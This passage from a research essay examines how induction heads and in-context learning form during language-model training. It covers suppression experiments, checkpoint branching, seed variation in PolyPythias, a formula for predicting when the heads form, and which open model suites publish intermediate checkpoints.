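- **Stricter suppression did more harm.** A second version also excluded tokens that resembled earlier ones, 52.5% of the total. Copying fell by 89%, and accuracy on the 34 tasks dropped to 10.9% with the usual prompts. That version discarded over half of the training signal, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to weaker induction heads.
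- **The main comparison uses one seed.** Two further seeds and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### The results side by side

| Intervention | Model | Did the ability move with the structure? | Main remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys (Olsson and colleagues) | Mostly small transformers | Yes, including in one-layer models | Another mechanism that uses the previous token |
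| Penalty on grammatical attention (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*) | 12-layer BERT | Partly: BLiMP fell from 74% to 67% | The penalty blocks information that any grammar mechanism needs |
| Penalty on copying attention (Aoyama and Wilcox) | Two-layer GPT-2 | Yes for the in-context learning score, mixed for reading times | The penalty disrupts training more widely |
| One active second-layer head (Singh and colleagues) | Two-layer transformer, image labels | Yes, both came later | Less capacity slows all learning |
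| Three trainable numbers (Muşat and colleagues) | Simplified two-layer transformer | Yes, both came slightly earlier | Ordinary text allows other mechanisms |
| No reward for copying (Şahin and colleagues) | 1 and 2.8 billion parameters | Yes for copying and the in-context learning score, no for most few-shot tasks | The few-shot tasks may rely on a substitute |

### When the network finds a substitute

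The last entry in the table is the main objection to suppression experiments. If an ability survives without a structure, the network can learn the ability some other way, but it may still have relied on that structure in the normal run.

A model can develop a substitute for a suppressed mechanism. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the models with suppressed grammatical attention had a sharp fall in loss at about step 6,000, well before the usual one. The researchers attribute this early fall to an alternative strategy that normally competes with grammatical attention. When they lifted the penalty early, grammatical attention still formed, and even formed sooner, but when they waited until the alternative was in place, it never rose suddenly.

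Şahin and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to suppress induction heads directly. They first penalised the attention pattern on repeated random sequences, and the model avoided it there but still used it to copy in natural text. Aoyama and Wilcox also used random sequences, both to penalise the pattern and to measure it, so their near-zero induction scores may overstate how far induction heads had disappeared on ordinary text. When Şahin and colleagues applied the penalty to natural text instead, the pattern faded everywhere, but the model learned to attend to the position next to the penalised one and copy from there.

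They also tried resetting the weights of every head whose induction score passed 0.3. With this intervention, a model with 160 million parameters formed three times as many induction heads as usual. Training tends to produce some mechanism for copying as long as copying lowers the loss, so they decided to remove that benefit.

The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying. On one test they copied better than ordinary models, with only 4 induction heads compared with 13 to 15. Some trained models already contain another way to copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, removed the heads that copy single tokens and found that models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Other heads, which copy whole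 words or concepts, were still working.

A researcher can check whether a surviving ability uses a substitute mechanism by comparing how the two models perform it. Şahin and colleagues removed previous-token heads from both models. Removing the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax model's accuracy declined gradually as they removed more. The two models evidently work differently, so we can't assume that the ordinary model performs few-shot tasks the way the Hapax model does.

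Removal experiments help here because they show what a normally trained model relies on. Yin and Steinhardt's removals suggest that few-shot tasks in larger models depend little on induction heads. Together with the Hapax result, this puts those tasks in the "no sign that the ability depends on the structure" cell of the first table, at least for finished models. Induction heads may still have produced the first rise in few-shot accuracy.

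### Branching from a common checkpoint

Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, in which several continuations start from the same checkpoint and differ in one factor. Researchers can also fork runs to complete the learning-rate decay at different checkpoints, as described earlier, but here the branches differ in whether the structure can form or keep working. Because the branches share the same training up to the checkpoint, differences in early training can't explain the result.

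Branching from a checkpoint avoids more training when the ability appears late. Suppose we want six runs, three with an intervention and three without. If the ability appears at step 100,000, six branches from step 98,000 to step 102,000 take 24,000 steps in total, compared with 612,000 for six runs from scratch. For induction heads in Pythia, six branches from step 512 to step 3,000 take about 15,000 steps, which is not much less than the 18,000 needed from scratch.

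Branching also offers a way to detect substitutes. A run that suppresses the structure from the start gives the network the whole of training to find another solution. If the researcher lets the structure form and suppresses it soon afterwards, a substitute usually has to develop while they watch:

| Ability after the structure is suppressed | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Falls and stays low | The structure carried the ability, and no substitute formed in the time allowed |
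| Falls, then recovers | The structure carried the ability, and a substitute took over |
| Does not change | The structure was idle, or a backup was already in place |

Each set of branches needs two kinds of control. Some branches should continue unchanged, because small random differences can have large effects early in training. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which runs restarted from an early checkpoint sometimes settled in separate regions of weight space, while those restarted later usually settled in the same one. Other branches should receive an equally strong intervention on something unrelated, such as a penalty on a different attention pattern or the random exclusion of tokens that Şahin and colleagues used. If the ability also declines in those branches, the disturbance itself is probably the cause.

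The effect of an intervention can also depend on when it starts. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the models turned out worst when the researchers switched off the penalty in the middle of the alternative strategy's transition, so suddenly changing the settings at such a moment can itself do damage. Barez and colleagues also describe critical periods, in which poor data early in training causes permanent deficits that the same data would not cause later. It is therefore worth branching from several checkpoints, some before the transition and some after it. For example, to test whether induction heads started the rise in Pythia's few-shot accuracy, one set of branches could start at step 512, before the rise, and another at step 2,000, during it.

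## Repeating the run and predicting the timing in advance

Most of the intervention experiments described so far use one to three training runs per condition. The value of such a comparison depends on how much two runs differ without any intervention. This variation also limits what can be concluded from the timing in a single run.

### One run is one observation

A run with 154 checkpoints contains only one formation of induction heads. Each checkpoint continues training from the one before it, so extra checkpoints help locate that event more precisely but don't reveal whether it would happen at the same step in another run. Suppose the step at which the heads form varies between runs with a standard deviation of 100 steps. Someone who saved the weights at every step of one run would know exactly when the heads formed in that run, but would still be uncertain by about 100 steps about when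 they typically form.

The same goes for the order of two events. If the heads form slightly before the ability improves in one run, that order could be due to chance. If both orders were equally likely, the heads would form first in all of five runs only about 3% of the time.

Repeat runs also make it possible to test whether an ability appears later in runs where induction heads form later, as it should if the heads produce it. Ten runs are barely enough, because the correlation between the two times then has to exceed 0.63 to reach the usual 5% significance level. The times also have to vary between runs by more than the gap between checkpoints, since smaller differences can't be measured reliably.

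What a repeat rules out depends on what the researcher changed:

| What changes | What it removes or tests | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Seed for the initial weights | Removes accidents of initialization | Schedule, data and data order |
| Data order | Removes effects of particular batches, such as a stretch of unusual text | Schedule and the general character of the data |
| Dataset | Tests dependence on one source of text | Schedule |
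| Schedule | Removes schedule artifacts | Data and architecture |
| Architecture | Tests whether the result is general | Often the schedule and data order |

The first four kinds of repeat don't remove a shared cause inside the network, because that cause would recur in every run. A new architecture can remove the shared cause only by separating it from the structure, as smeared keys did.

Researchers often change several of these at once. If the result still holds, they have tested all the changes together, but if it doesn't, they can't tell which change was responsible. Xu's comparison of three models has this problem because the models may differ in both data and architecture.

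### How independent the existing models are

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 models once. The models differ in depth, width or architecture, so they did not all start from the same weights, and an accident of initialization can't explain why so many went through the phase change. But within each dataset, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, so a stretch of unusually repetitive text would have reached all of them at the same point in training.

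To check this, the team trained another set of small models on a second dataset of only internet books. The first dataset mixed web pages, books and smaller sources, including about 10% Python code. The phase change developed the same way on both, so in small models it doesn't depend on a particular batch or on the code. The smeared-key models support this conclusion, because they saw the original examples in the original order and still went through the phase change at a different time.

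The full-scale models all trained on one dataset, in the same order. That dataset was an improved version of the first one, so the full-scale models probably didn't share batches with the small models.

Two outside researchers added comments to the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appear reliably in two-layer models without MLPs. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These findings are independent evidence that induction heads recur, but neither researcher reported when the heads formed.

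The Pythia models differ in size, but they all trained on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size, sequence length and number of warmup steps. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 in seven of these models. This is good evidence that size has little effect on when the heads appear. But it is close to a single observation about why they appear around step 1,000, because an unusual batch or a schedule artifact would have affected all seven models.

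### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines how much Pythia's results depend on chance. It adds nine training runs at each of five model sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the original runs, that makes ten seeds per size, 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

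Most results were stable. On the tests the models could do at all, accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 whatever the seed. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, also started improving around then and mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

The agreement on timing is less precise than it sounds, because the researchers tested accuracy only at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps. Two seeds whose accuracy began rising sharply at steps 1,100 and 2,900 would look the same.

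Runs with different seeds also agreed less on individual answers than on overall accuracy, so two runs can reach the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Their agreement on answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. The researchers suspect that the early peak is an artefact of all the models starting with the same wrong answers.

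Two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Their loss spiked during training and performance dropped suddenly. That model, the largest, was trained ten times, so anyone who had done only one of those runs would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. With only ten runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Because each seed changed both the initial weights and the batches, we can't say which caused the failures.

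The researchers also divided each run into phases, using summary statistics of the weights such as their average size. In each of the four smaller models, the first change of phase came at a similar step in every seed, typically between 2,000 and 7,000 depending on model size. In the largest model, even without the two outliers, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600. Timing in this model therefore depends heavily on which event we date.

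All 50 runs used the same learning-rate schedule, batch size, sequence length, dataset and code, so an artifact of the schedule would recur in every run. At least one measurement does seem to follow the schedule. In all five model sizes, the directions used by the probes turned most between checkpoints at around step 2,000, the first checkpoint after warmup, and then turned less as the learning rate declined. Someone who relied on repetition alone would have taken this pattern for a very robust stage of learning.

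Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that core functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless of size or seed, citing induction heads as an example. But they did not score induction heads in each seed, so that part of the conclusion rests on earlier studies of single runs. The checkpoints are public, so someone could do the scoring without training new models, but the results might not help much with the correlation test. If the step at which the heads form varies by 10% around step 1,000, nearly all of them will form between steps 512 and 2,000, and Pythia has only one checkpoint in between. The researchers also warn that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal how the transitions are connected.

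### Predicting when induction heads form

A repeat run can show that a change happens at the same point in training again. Predicting when it will happen under untried settings is a harder test, because the prediction can be too early or too late by any amount.

The formula from the section on warmup is the closest thing to such a prediction for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 35 models, varying the number of sequences per step from 4 to 512 and the number of tokens per sequence from 4 to 2,048, usually one at a time.

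Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed, although the confidence interval is consistent with a tenfold larger model needing anywhere from 26% fewer steps to 33% more. This explains why models of every size in a family trained with one batch size and sequence length form the heads at the same point, and why that agreement is weak evidence about what causes the heads to form.

The predicted and observed times at which the heads appear, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because converting steps into tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by the number of tokens per step, which varies by a factor of 4,096 across the models. Even a formula that predicted the same step for every run would show a strong correlation. In the paper's cross-validation, which is a fairer test, the researchers fitted the formula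 to 28 models and predicted the step for the other seven. Across the five rounds, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the step.

They also trained six of the settings with three seeds each. The next table converts the average dates to tokens and compares them with the formula. These settings also contributed to the fit, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

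| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Formula (million tokens) | Observed (million tokens) | Gap between checkpoints (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 21 | 10 |
| 16 | 256 | 27 | 28 | 10 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 | 53 | 10 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 | 94 | 10 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 170 | 127 | 100 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 | 426 | 100 |

Seeds made little difference, with standard deviations between 2% and 16%. Five of the six errors are smaller than the gap between checkpoints. The exception is the fourth row, where the heads formed much later than predicted. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens per sequence should have cut the number of steps by 35%, but cut it by only 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest this may be because longer sequences also make the right earlier token harder to find, so the benefit of extra length may run out.

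The exponents are not settled either. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), a first version of the work, gave both variables an exponent of 0.5 and reported a correlation of 0.98. (The printed formula is meant to give steps, but it matches the paper's findings only if it gives tokens.) The version published at the ICML conference in 2026 has exponents of 0.37 for sequences per step and 0.62 for tokens per sequence. When the researchers fitted only the six settings in the table, they got 0.47 and 0.59.

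For an argument from timing, the more interesting result is that they fitted the same kind of formula to an ability, continuing a repeated random sequence. They measured it in two ways: how often the model's top choice was right, and how highly it ranked the right token on average. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the fitted formulas give these dates relative to the heads:

| Sequences per step | Average rank starts to improve | Accuracy starts to improve |
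|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 times as many steps | 4.3 times as many steps |
| 16 | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 128 | 0.9 times | 2.0 times |

The average rank changes at close to the time the heads form, even though that time varies by a factor of about 3.6 across these settings. We would expect this if the heads produce the ability, and it is much stronger evidence than matching timing in a single run. A shared cause that responded to batch size in the same way could also explain the result. Accuracy improves later, largely because it is a pass/fail score.

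### Whether the heads form at all

The formula assumes that the heads will form. They never formed in runs with 4, 8 or 16 tokens per sequence, and Aoyama and colleagues left those runs out of the fit. For 16 sequences of 16 tokens, the formula predicts that they will form at about step 37,000, but none had formed after 3.9 million steps.

To find out what the heads need, they generated artificial text and controlled two properties of it. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, the best head's score reached half of its maximum roughly where

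reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time. If 90% are repeats, 16% is enough.

This boundary doesn't hold for ordinary text. Web text cut into 1,024-token sequences has an average frequency of 46% and a reliability of 14%, below the 21% the boundary would require, but induction heads form anyway. One possible reason is that some passages have far more repetition than the average. The artificial text also had a smaller vocabulary, and the researchers controlled its repetition only in the second half of each sequence.

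In natural text, raising the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens made the heads' scores rise faster once the rise began, but had no significant effect on when it began. With only seven usable settings, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the start time.

### Explaining a date afterwards

Many developmental studies work in the other direction. They find a change in some measurement and then look for a known event that happened at the same time. Work on the local learning coefficient is a prominent example. The coefficient describes how much freedom the weights have to move without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

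ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just x², y can take any value, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights can change without harm. The method mentioned earlier for tracking individual heads without a list of patterns uses a version of this coefficient.

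In transformers, estimates of the coefficient change direction at points that match known developmental events. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call this evidence largely retrospective, because researchers detected the transitions and matched them to events only after training. They add that nobody had yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. Researchers can therefore choose which bends to count and which events to compare them with after they have seen the curve.

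In PolyPythias, the number of checkpoints that each run of the 410-million-parameter model spent in each phase explained 99% of the variance in final performance across seeds. Two bad runs account for much of that variance, so the figure mostly reflects how well the phase counts separate those runs from the others. But predicting final performance from an unfinished run required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

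Some forecasts have succeeded, but they predicted abilities rather than the structures behind them. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared as they added fine-tuning data. This let them predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula falls somewhere in between. Cross-validation tests it on runs left out of the fit, but those runs come from the same experiment, and all of their own models used a 1% warmup. Olsson and colleagues' small models, which were not part of the fit, provide another test. Those models trained on 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The formula predicts that the heads begin to form at about step 360 in these models, but the phase change began at about step 950.

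The difference is easy to explain afterwards. By the square law, a warmup of 1,430 steps would delay an event that needs 360 steps at the peak learning rate until about step 1,000, which is almost exactly right. But the sequences are also four times as long as any in the fit, and the fourth row of the table suggests that the formula's predictions are too early for long sequences. The heads may also have begun to form before the phase change was visible.

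A new run could distinguish between the first two explanations if someone wrote down the predictions beforehand. With the same model and data but a warmup of 100 steps, the heads should begin to form at about step 410 if warmup caused the delay, or still at about step 950 if the long sequences caused it. The prediction should also include when the in-context learning score will change, because correctly predicting only when the heads form would not show what they do.

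## Which models can be examined, and how far the findings carry

Every check described so far needs checkpoints saved during training, and the developers of the most capable models rarely release them. So a researcher usually has to test a developmental claim on an open model suite, then argue that the result also holds for a larger model that trained for longer and in more stages.

### Open weights and open checkpoints

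In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Lambert's examples are Meta's Llama and, from China, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Open-source models, such as Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin, also come with their training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Outsiders can use Claude and GPT only through their developers' servers.

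Neither label guarantees intermediate checkpoints. "Open weights" normally refers to the final weights, and a release may not even include the base model, which is the model at the end of pretraining, before post-training teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so outsiders can't tell which of its structures existed before post-training.

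If a developer releases only the base model and the finished one, outsiders have two checkpoints to compare. Every change from post-training happened between those checkpoints, so the shared timing of two changes is no evidence that they are linked.

### The suites available in late 2026

The table lists the main open suites as of early December 2026. The figures for Pythia, OLMo 1B and OLMoE come mainly from Xu. Most of the others come from the developers' pages, such as *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* from Hugging Face, *Apertus 70B 2509* from Swiss AI and *Prelude 9B* from OpenEuroLLM. Where a cell has a dash, readers can check the list of branches in the model's online repository.

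| Suite | Largest model (parameters) | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Earliest checkpoint after training begins | Also public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model | 2 million tokens | Nine more seeds for five sizes |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 1 billion | 3.0 trillion | – | 2 billion tokens | Data and code |
| OLMoE (September 2024) | 7 billion, 1 billion active | 5.1 trillion | – | 20 billion tokens | Data, code and logs |
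| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 32 billion | Up to 6 trillion | – | Step 150 (7B model) | Reinforcement-learning checkpoints (32B model) |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11.1 trillion | 118, plus 10 from training on long texts | 94 billion tokens | A checkpoint for each post-training step |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | – | – | Scripts that rebuild the data |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion (32B), 5.9 trillion (7B) | – | – | Post-training checkpoints and data |
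| Olmicro (November 2026) | 2.7 billion | Up to 5.3 trillion | 1,707 across five models | Step 1,000 | Full training state |
| Prelude (December 2026) | 9 billion | About 10 trillion | About 500 | About 20 billion tokens | Logs and configuration |

The last two figures for Prelude's checkpoints are my calculation from OpenEuroLLM's interval of 2,400 steps, at 8.39 million tokens a step.

Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin 32B and LLM360's 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 as fully open. Swiss AI has since extended the training of its larger Apertus model to 17 trillion tokens and its smaller one to 19 trillion, adding images and audio. In the model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI promised to publish intermediate checkpoints within weeks. Prelude is so new that OpenEuroLLM was still preparing the data from the final training phase when GeekRadar published *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's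 training record* on 4 December 2026. Until that data is released, nobody outside OpenEuroLLM can properly separate its effects from those of the training schedule.

A repository may also be missing files. A user described missing weight files in KnutJaegersberg's thread *Steps stage 1 incomplete weights?*, and a reply confirmed that two of OLMo 2 32B's checkpoints were incomplete. Checking the files before planning a study around particular steps can reveal such problems.

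### Events before the first public checkpoint

The earliest public checkpoint is at 2 million tokens for Pythia-1B, 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE. For SmolLM3 it is at 94 billion, which is nearly a third of Pythia's entire training.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what happens in these gaps. SmolLM3's batches hold 576 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so induction heads should begin to form at about step 320, but the first public checkpoint is at step 40,000. In Prelude, the heads should begin to form at about step 200, and the first checkpoint at the regular interval is at step 2,400. The formula's estimates are probably too early for long sequences, but even if the heads began to form at ten times the predicted step, they would do so before these checkpoints.

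Pythia is therefore still the best large suite for studying events in the first few billion tokens, and researchers continue to use it. Its later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes them less suited to studying fast processes. Wang and colleagues tested whether recent changes in Pythia's weights predict the changes over the next five checkpoints. They call this a short horizon, but it covers 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, which is several times as long as the phase change in Olsson and colleagues' models.

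Pythia is also too weak for many questions, because researchers can't date the onset of an ability that the model never gains. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2 built Olmicro as a modern successor, with five sizes trained by one recipe and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training. But Olmicro lacks Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints, so a transition in the first 1,000 steps would be over before its first checkpoint.

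Where the code and data are public, someone can repeat the start of the run and save checkpoints more often. Ai2 reports that pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight GPUs, so the first 1% should take about 15 minutes. Repeating the start is affordable even for a much larger model. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 32B for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024. At their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, repeating the first 20 billion tokens would cost about $7,000. The repeat would not produce exactly the same weights as the original unless the hardware and software behaved identically, so it could show when an event usually happens but not exactly when it happened in the original run.

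In *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, the group cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of Olmo 3 32B's fine-tuning, part of its post-training, with the original data in the original order. The group published checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. It wanted to find out when the model starts to remark that it is being tested.

A training-time intervention that branches from a later checkpoint needs the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights. Without that state, the optimizer has to rebuild its running averages, which disturbs the first steps of every branch. A control branch without the intervention would show the same disturbance, so the comparison can still be fair, but neither branch continues the original run exactly. Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes the full training state.

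### What it costs to keep checkpoints

In 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes. The table gives the storage for a series of checkpoints as long as Pythia's. The last column assumes that each checkpoint instead holds a 32-bit copy of the weights and the two 32-bit running averages that Adam uses, for a total of 12 bytes per weight.

| Parameters | One copy of the weights | 154 copies | 154 checkpoints with optimizer state |
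|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 2.2 TB | 13 TB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 9.9 TB | 59 TB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 22 TB | 129 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 308 TB | 1,850 TB |

Storing 154 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights would cost about $6,000 a month, at a cloud price of around $20 per terabyte per month. For a model the size of Olmo 3 32B, storage would cost about $200 a month, while Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training that model at $2.75 million. Downloads would add to the cost, but storage is unlikely to be the main reason developers keep checkpoints private.

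Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason for withholding checkpoints. A series of checkpoints could help a competitor work out when the developer changed the data or the learning rate, and what each change achieved. Ai2, which argues for openness, estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work instead of the final model. A company that has paid for that work has a motive to keep the results secret.

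Safety could be another reason to withhold checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, since they have had no safety training. OpenEuroLLM gives users this warning about Prelude. This reason is weaker for developers who already publish their base models, because the final base model has had no more safety training than the earlier checkpoints and is usually more capable.

I have inferred these motives, which the companies have not stated as policy. Ai2 does explain one case, saying that a checkpointing fault left only the last few reinforcement-learning checkpoints of *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* available for release.

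### What outsiders can learn about frontier models

Some developers publish measurements without the models behind them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is useful evidence about how quickly models are improving, but it doesn't show when a structure formed within one training run. Even a full loss curve for a single run wouldn't reveal most individual skills.

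Developers can also study their own checkpoints and publish what they find. Olsson and colleagues did this with their full-scale models, which Anthropic was already using for several other projects. Outsiders can read the published graphs, but they can't apply a different threshold or score the same heads for something else. If a paper leaves out a detail, only the developer can supply it. Olsson and colleagues, for example, don't give the warmup length for their full-scale models.

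A third arrangement puts outside evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

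To judge developmental claims, evaluators need this access to include intermediate checkpoints and enough compute to run tests on them. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can remove a head from it but can't find out when the head formed. Access to the training logs would also let the evaluator check for schedule artifacts. To test whether a structure produces an ability, someone would have to restart training from a saved checkpoint, which is a much larger request. A published report should therefore state which checkpoints the evaluators ran and who chose them.

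### Olsson and colleagues' argument from continuity

Outsiders can't examine frontier models directly, so they have to extrapolate. Olsson and colleagues also had to extrapolate, on a smaller scale, because their best experiments were on models with at most six layers. Their last argument is that the measurements look alike at every size. Their full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, all go through the phase change, gain about the same amount of in-context learning and form induction heads. They ask at what size the mechanism would change, if it does, and why no measurement shows the change.

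The in-context learning score may not be able to detect such a change. Olsson and colleagues found that the score after the phase change is almost the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, a result they list as unexplained. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains all of this advantage very early in the text, mostly within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss of both models falls by about the same amount.

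Olsson and colleagues suggest that the later gains are harder for the large model, which starts from a lower loss. If so, the two models reach the same score by improving on different predictions. A small model might get most of its 0.4 nats from predicting repeated names, while a large one gets more of its 0.4 nats from following an argument or a writing style. Equal scores would then be weak evidence that the models use the same mechanisms.

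Other measurements do change with size:

- The full-scale models with more than 16 layers have a few heads that attend where an induction head would, but make the token they find less likely.
- Before the phase change, the loss falls faster in large models than in small ones. Afterwards it falls faster in the small ones.

The two observations show that models of different sizes are less alike than the main graphs suggest, but neither shows that something other than induction heads produces in-context learning in large models.

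Olsson and colleagues graded the argument from continuity as only an analogy, and their own main doubt is that the shared-cause objection may grow stronger with size. Larger models have more room for mechanisms that combine heads from different layers, so above some size those other than induction could together account for more of the improvement. We can count the possible combinations. With L layers of H heads each, the number of pairs of heads in different layers is

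H² × L(L − 1)/2

| Model | Heads in total | Pairs in different layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 12 heads each | 24 | 144 |
| 6 layers, 12 heads each | 72 | 2,160 |
| 16 layers, 32 heads each | 512 | 122,880 |
| 40 layers, 40 heads each | 1,600 | 1,248,000 |

Most of these pairs probably do nothing useful together. But the largest model has almost 9,000 times as many pairs as the two-layer model, so failing to find an alternative to induction in two layers doesn't rule out one in a forty-layer model.

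The best evidence for continuity comes from individual heads in the large models. Olsson and colleagues gave their 40-layer model lines such as "April frog: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3". Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the type of pairing determined the number. At each colon, one head in layer 26 put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. There were four types, so evenly spread attention would give about 25%. The same head also meets their definition of an induction head when tested on random repeated text.

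So a head that copies can also do something more abstract, but its attention pattern doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on it. Later results from Şahin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn many few-shot tasks with little copying, so I would not treat this head as typical of how large models learn from examples.

### Evidence on circuits across sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested continuity more directly in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of every size developed the abilities, and the kinds of component behind them, after similar numbers of tokens. Individual heads dropped out of a circuit and others replaced them, but the overall algorithm usually stayed the same.

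This supports extrapolating an algorithm more than extrapolating a list of heads. But it covers only one model family, across a fortyfold range of sizes, and the similar token counts may reflect only the training settings that the Pythia models share.

Xu found the same turnover of heads in three models from different families. Xu identified the induction heads separately at each checkpoint and compared the set that first formed with the set at the end of training. The Jaccard index, the number of heads found in both sets divided by the number found in either, was between 0.29 and 0.33. If each set had ten heads, an index of 0.33 would mean that they shared five. A researcher who finds the induction heads at the phase change should therefore identify them again in the final model before claiming that the same heads still perform induction.

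In Yin and Steinhardt's removal experiments, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks as models grew. An account that fits small models can therefore be less accurate for larger ones, even at sizes researchers can already test.

The same behaviour can also come from a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second kind of induction head that doesn't need a previous-token head. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next token after that copy. This works because GPT-2 adds position information to the hidden state, which Olsson and colleagues' own models don't do. Both kinds of head would pass the same test on repeated random text, so an onset measured with that test could belong to either mechanism.

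### How newer models differ

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, called experts. OLMoE has 64 experts and uses eight for each token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Xu found no attention sinks in the first two layers of OLMoE at any checkpoint, and the same was true of two ordinary models, Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B. But in the third layer, a sink first appeared after about 264 billion training tokens in OLMo 1B and about 2.5 trillion in OLMoE. Comparing one model of each kind isn't enough to attribute the difference to the experts, particularly as the training data may also have differed.

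Olmicro differs more from the models in which researchers first studied induction heads. Four-fifths of its layers are recurrent and carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. The rest have full attention. A model like this could copy from earlier text through its recurrent layers, and someone who measured only attention heads would miss that copying.

Training has also become much longer. Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 25 per parameter for the largest model, compared with about 170 for Olmo 3 32B and 3,700 for SmolLM3. Researchers can't use Pythia to study changes that happen only after 300 billion tokens, and some changes do seem to come that late. OLMo-2 7B goes through the same three phases as Pythia, but Li and colleagues saw signs that its hidden states expanded and contracted again late in training. A researcher who had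 stopped at Pythia's length might have reported that there were only three phases.

Another difficulty is that developers now prepare models for post-training well before it begins. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage that follows Olmo 3's main pretraining. An ability that first appears in post-training may therefore rely on a mechanism that formed in that earlier stage.

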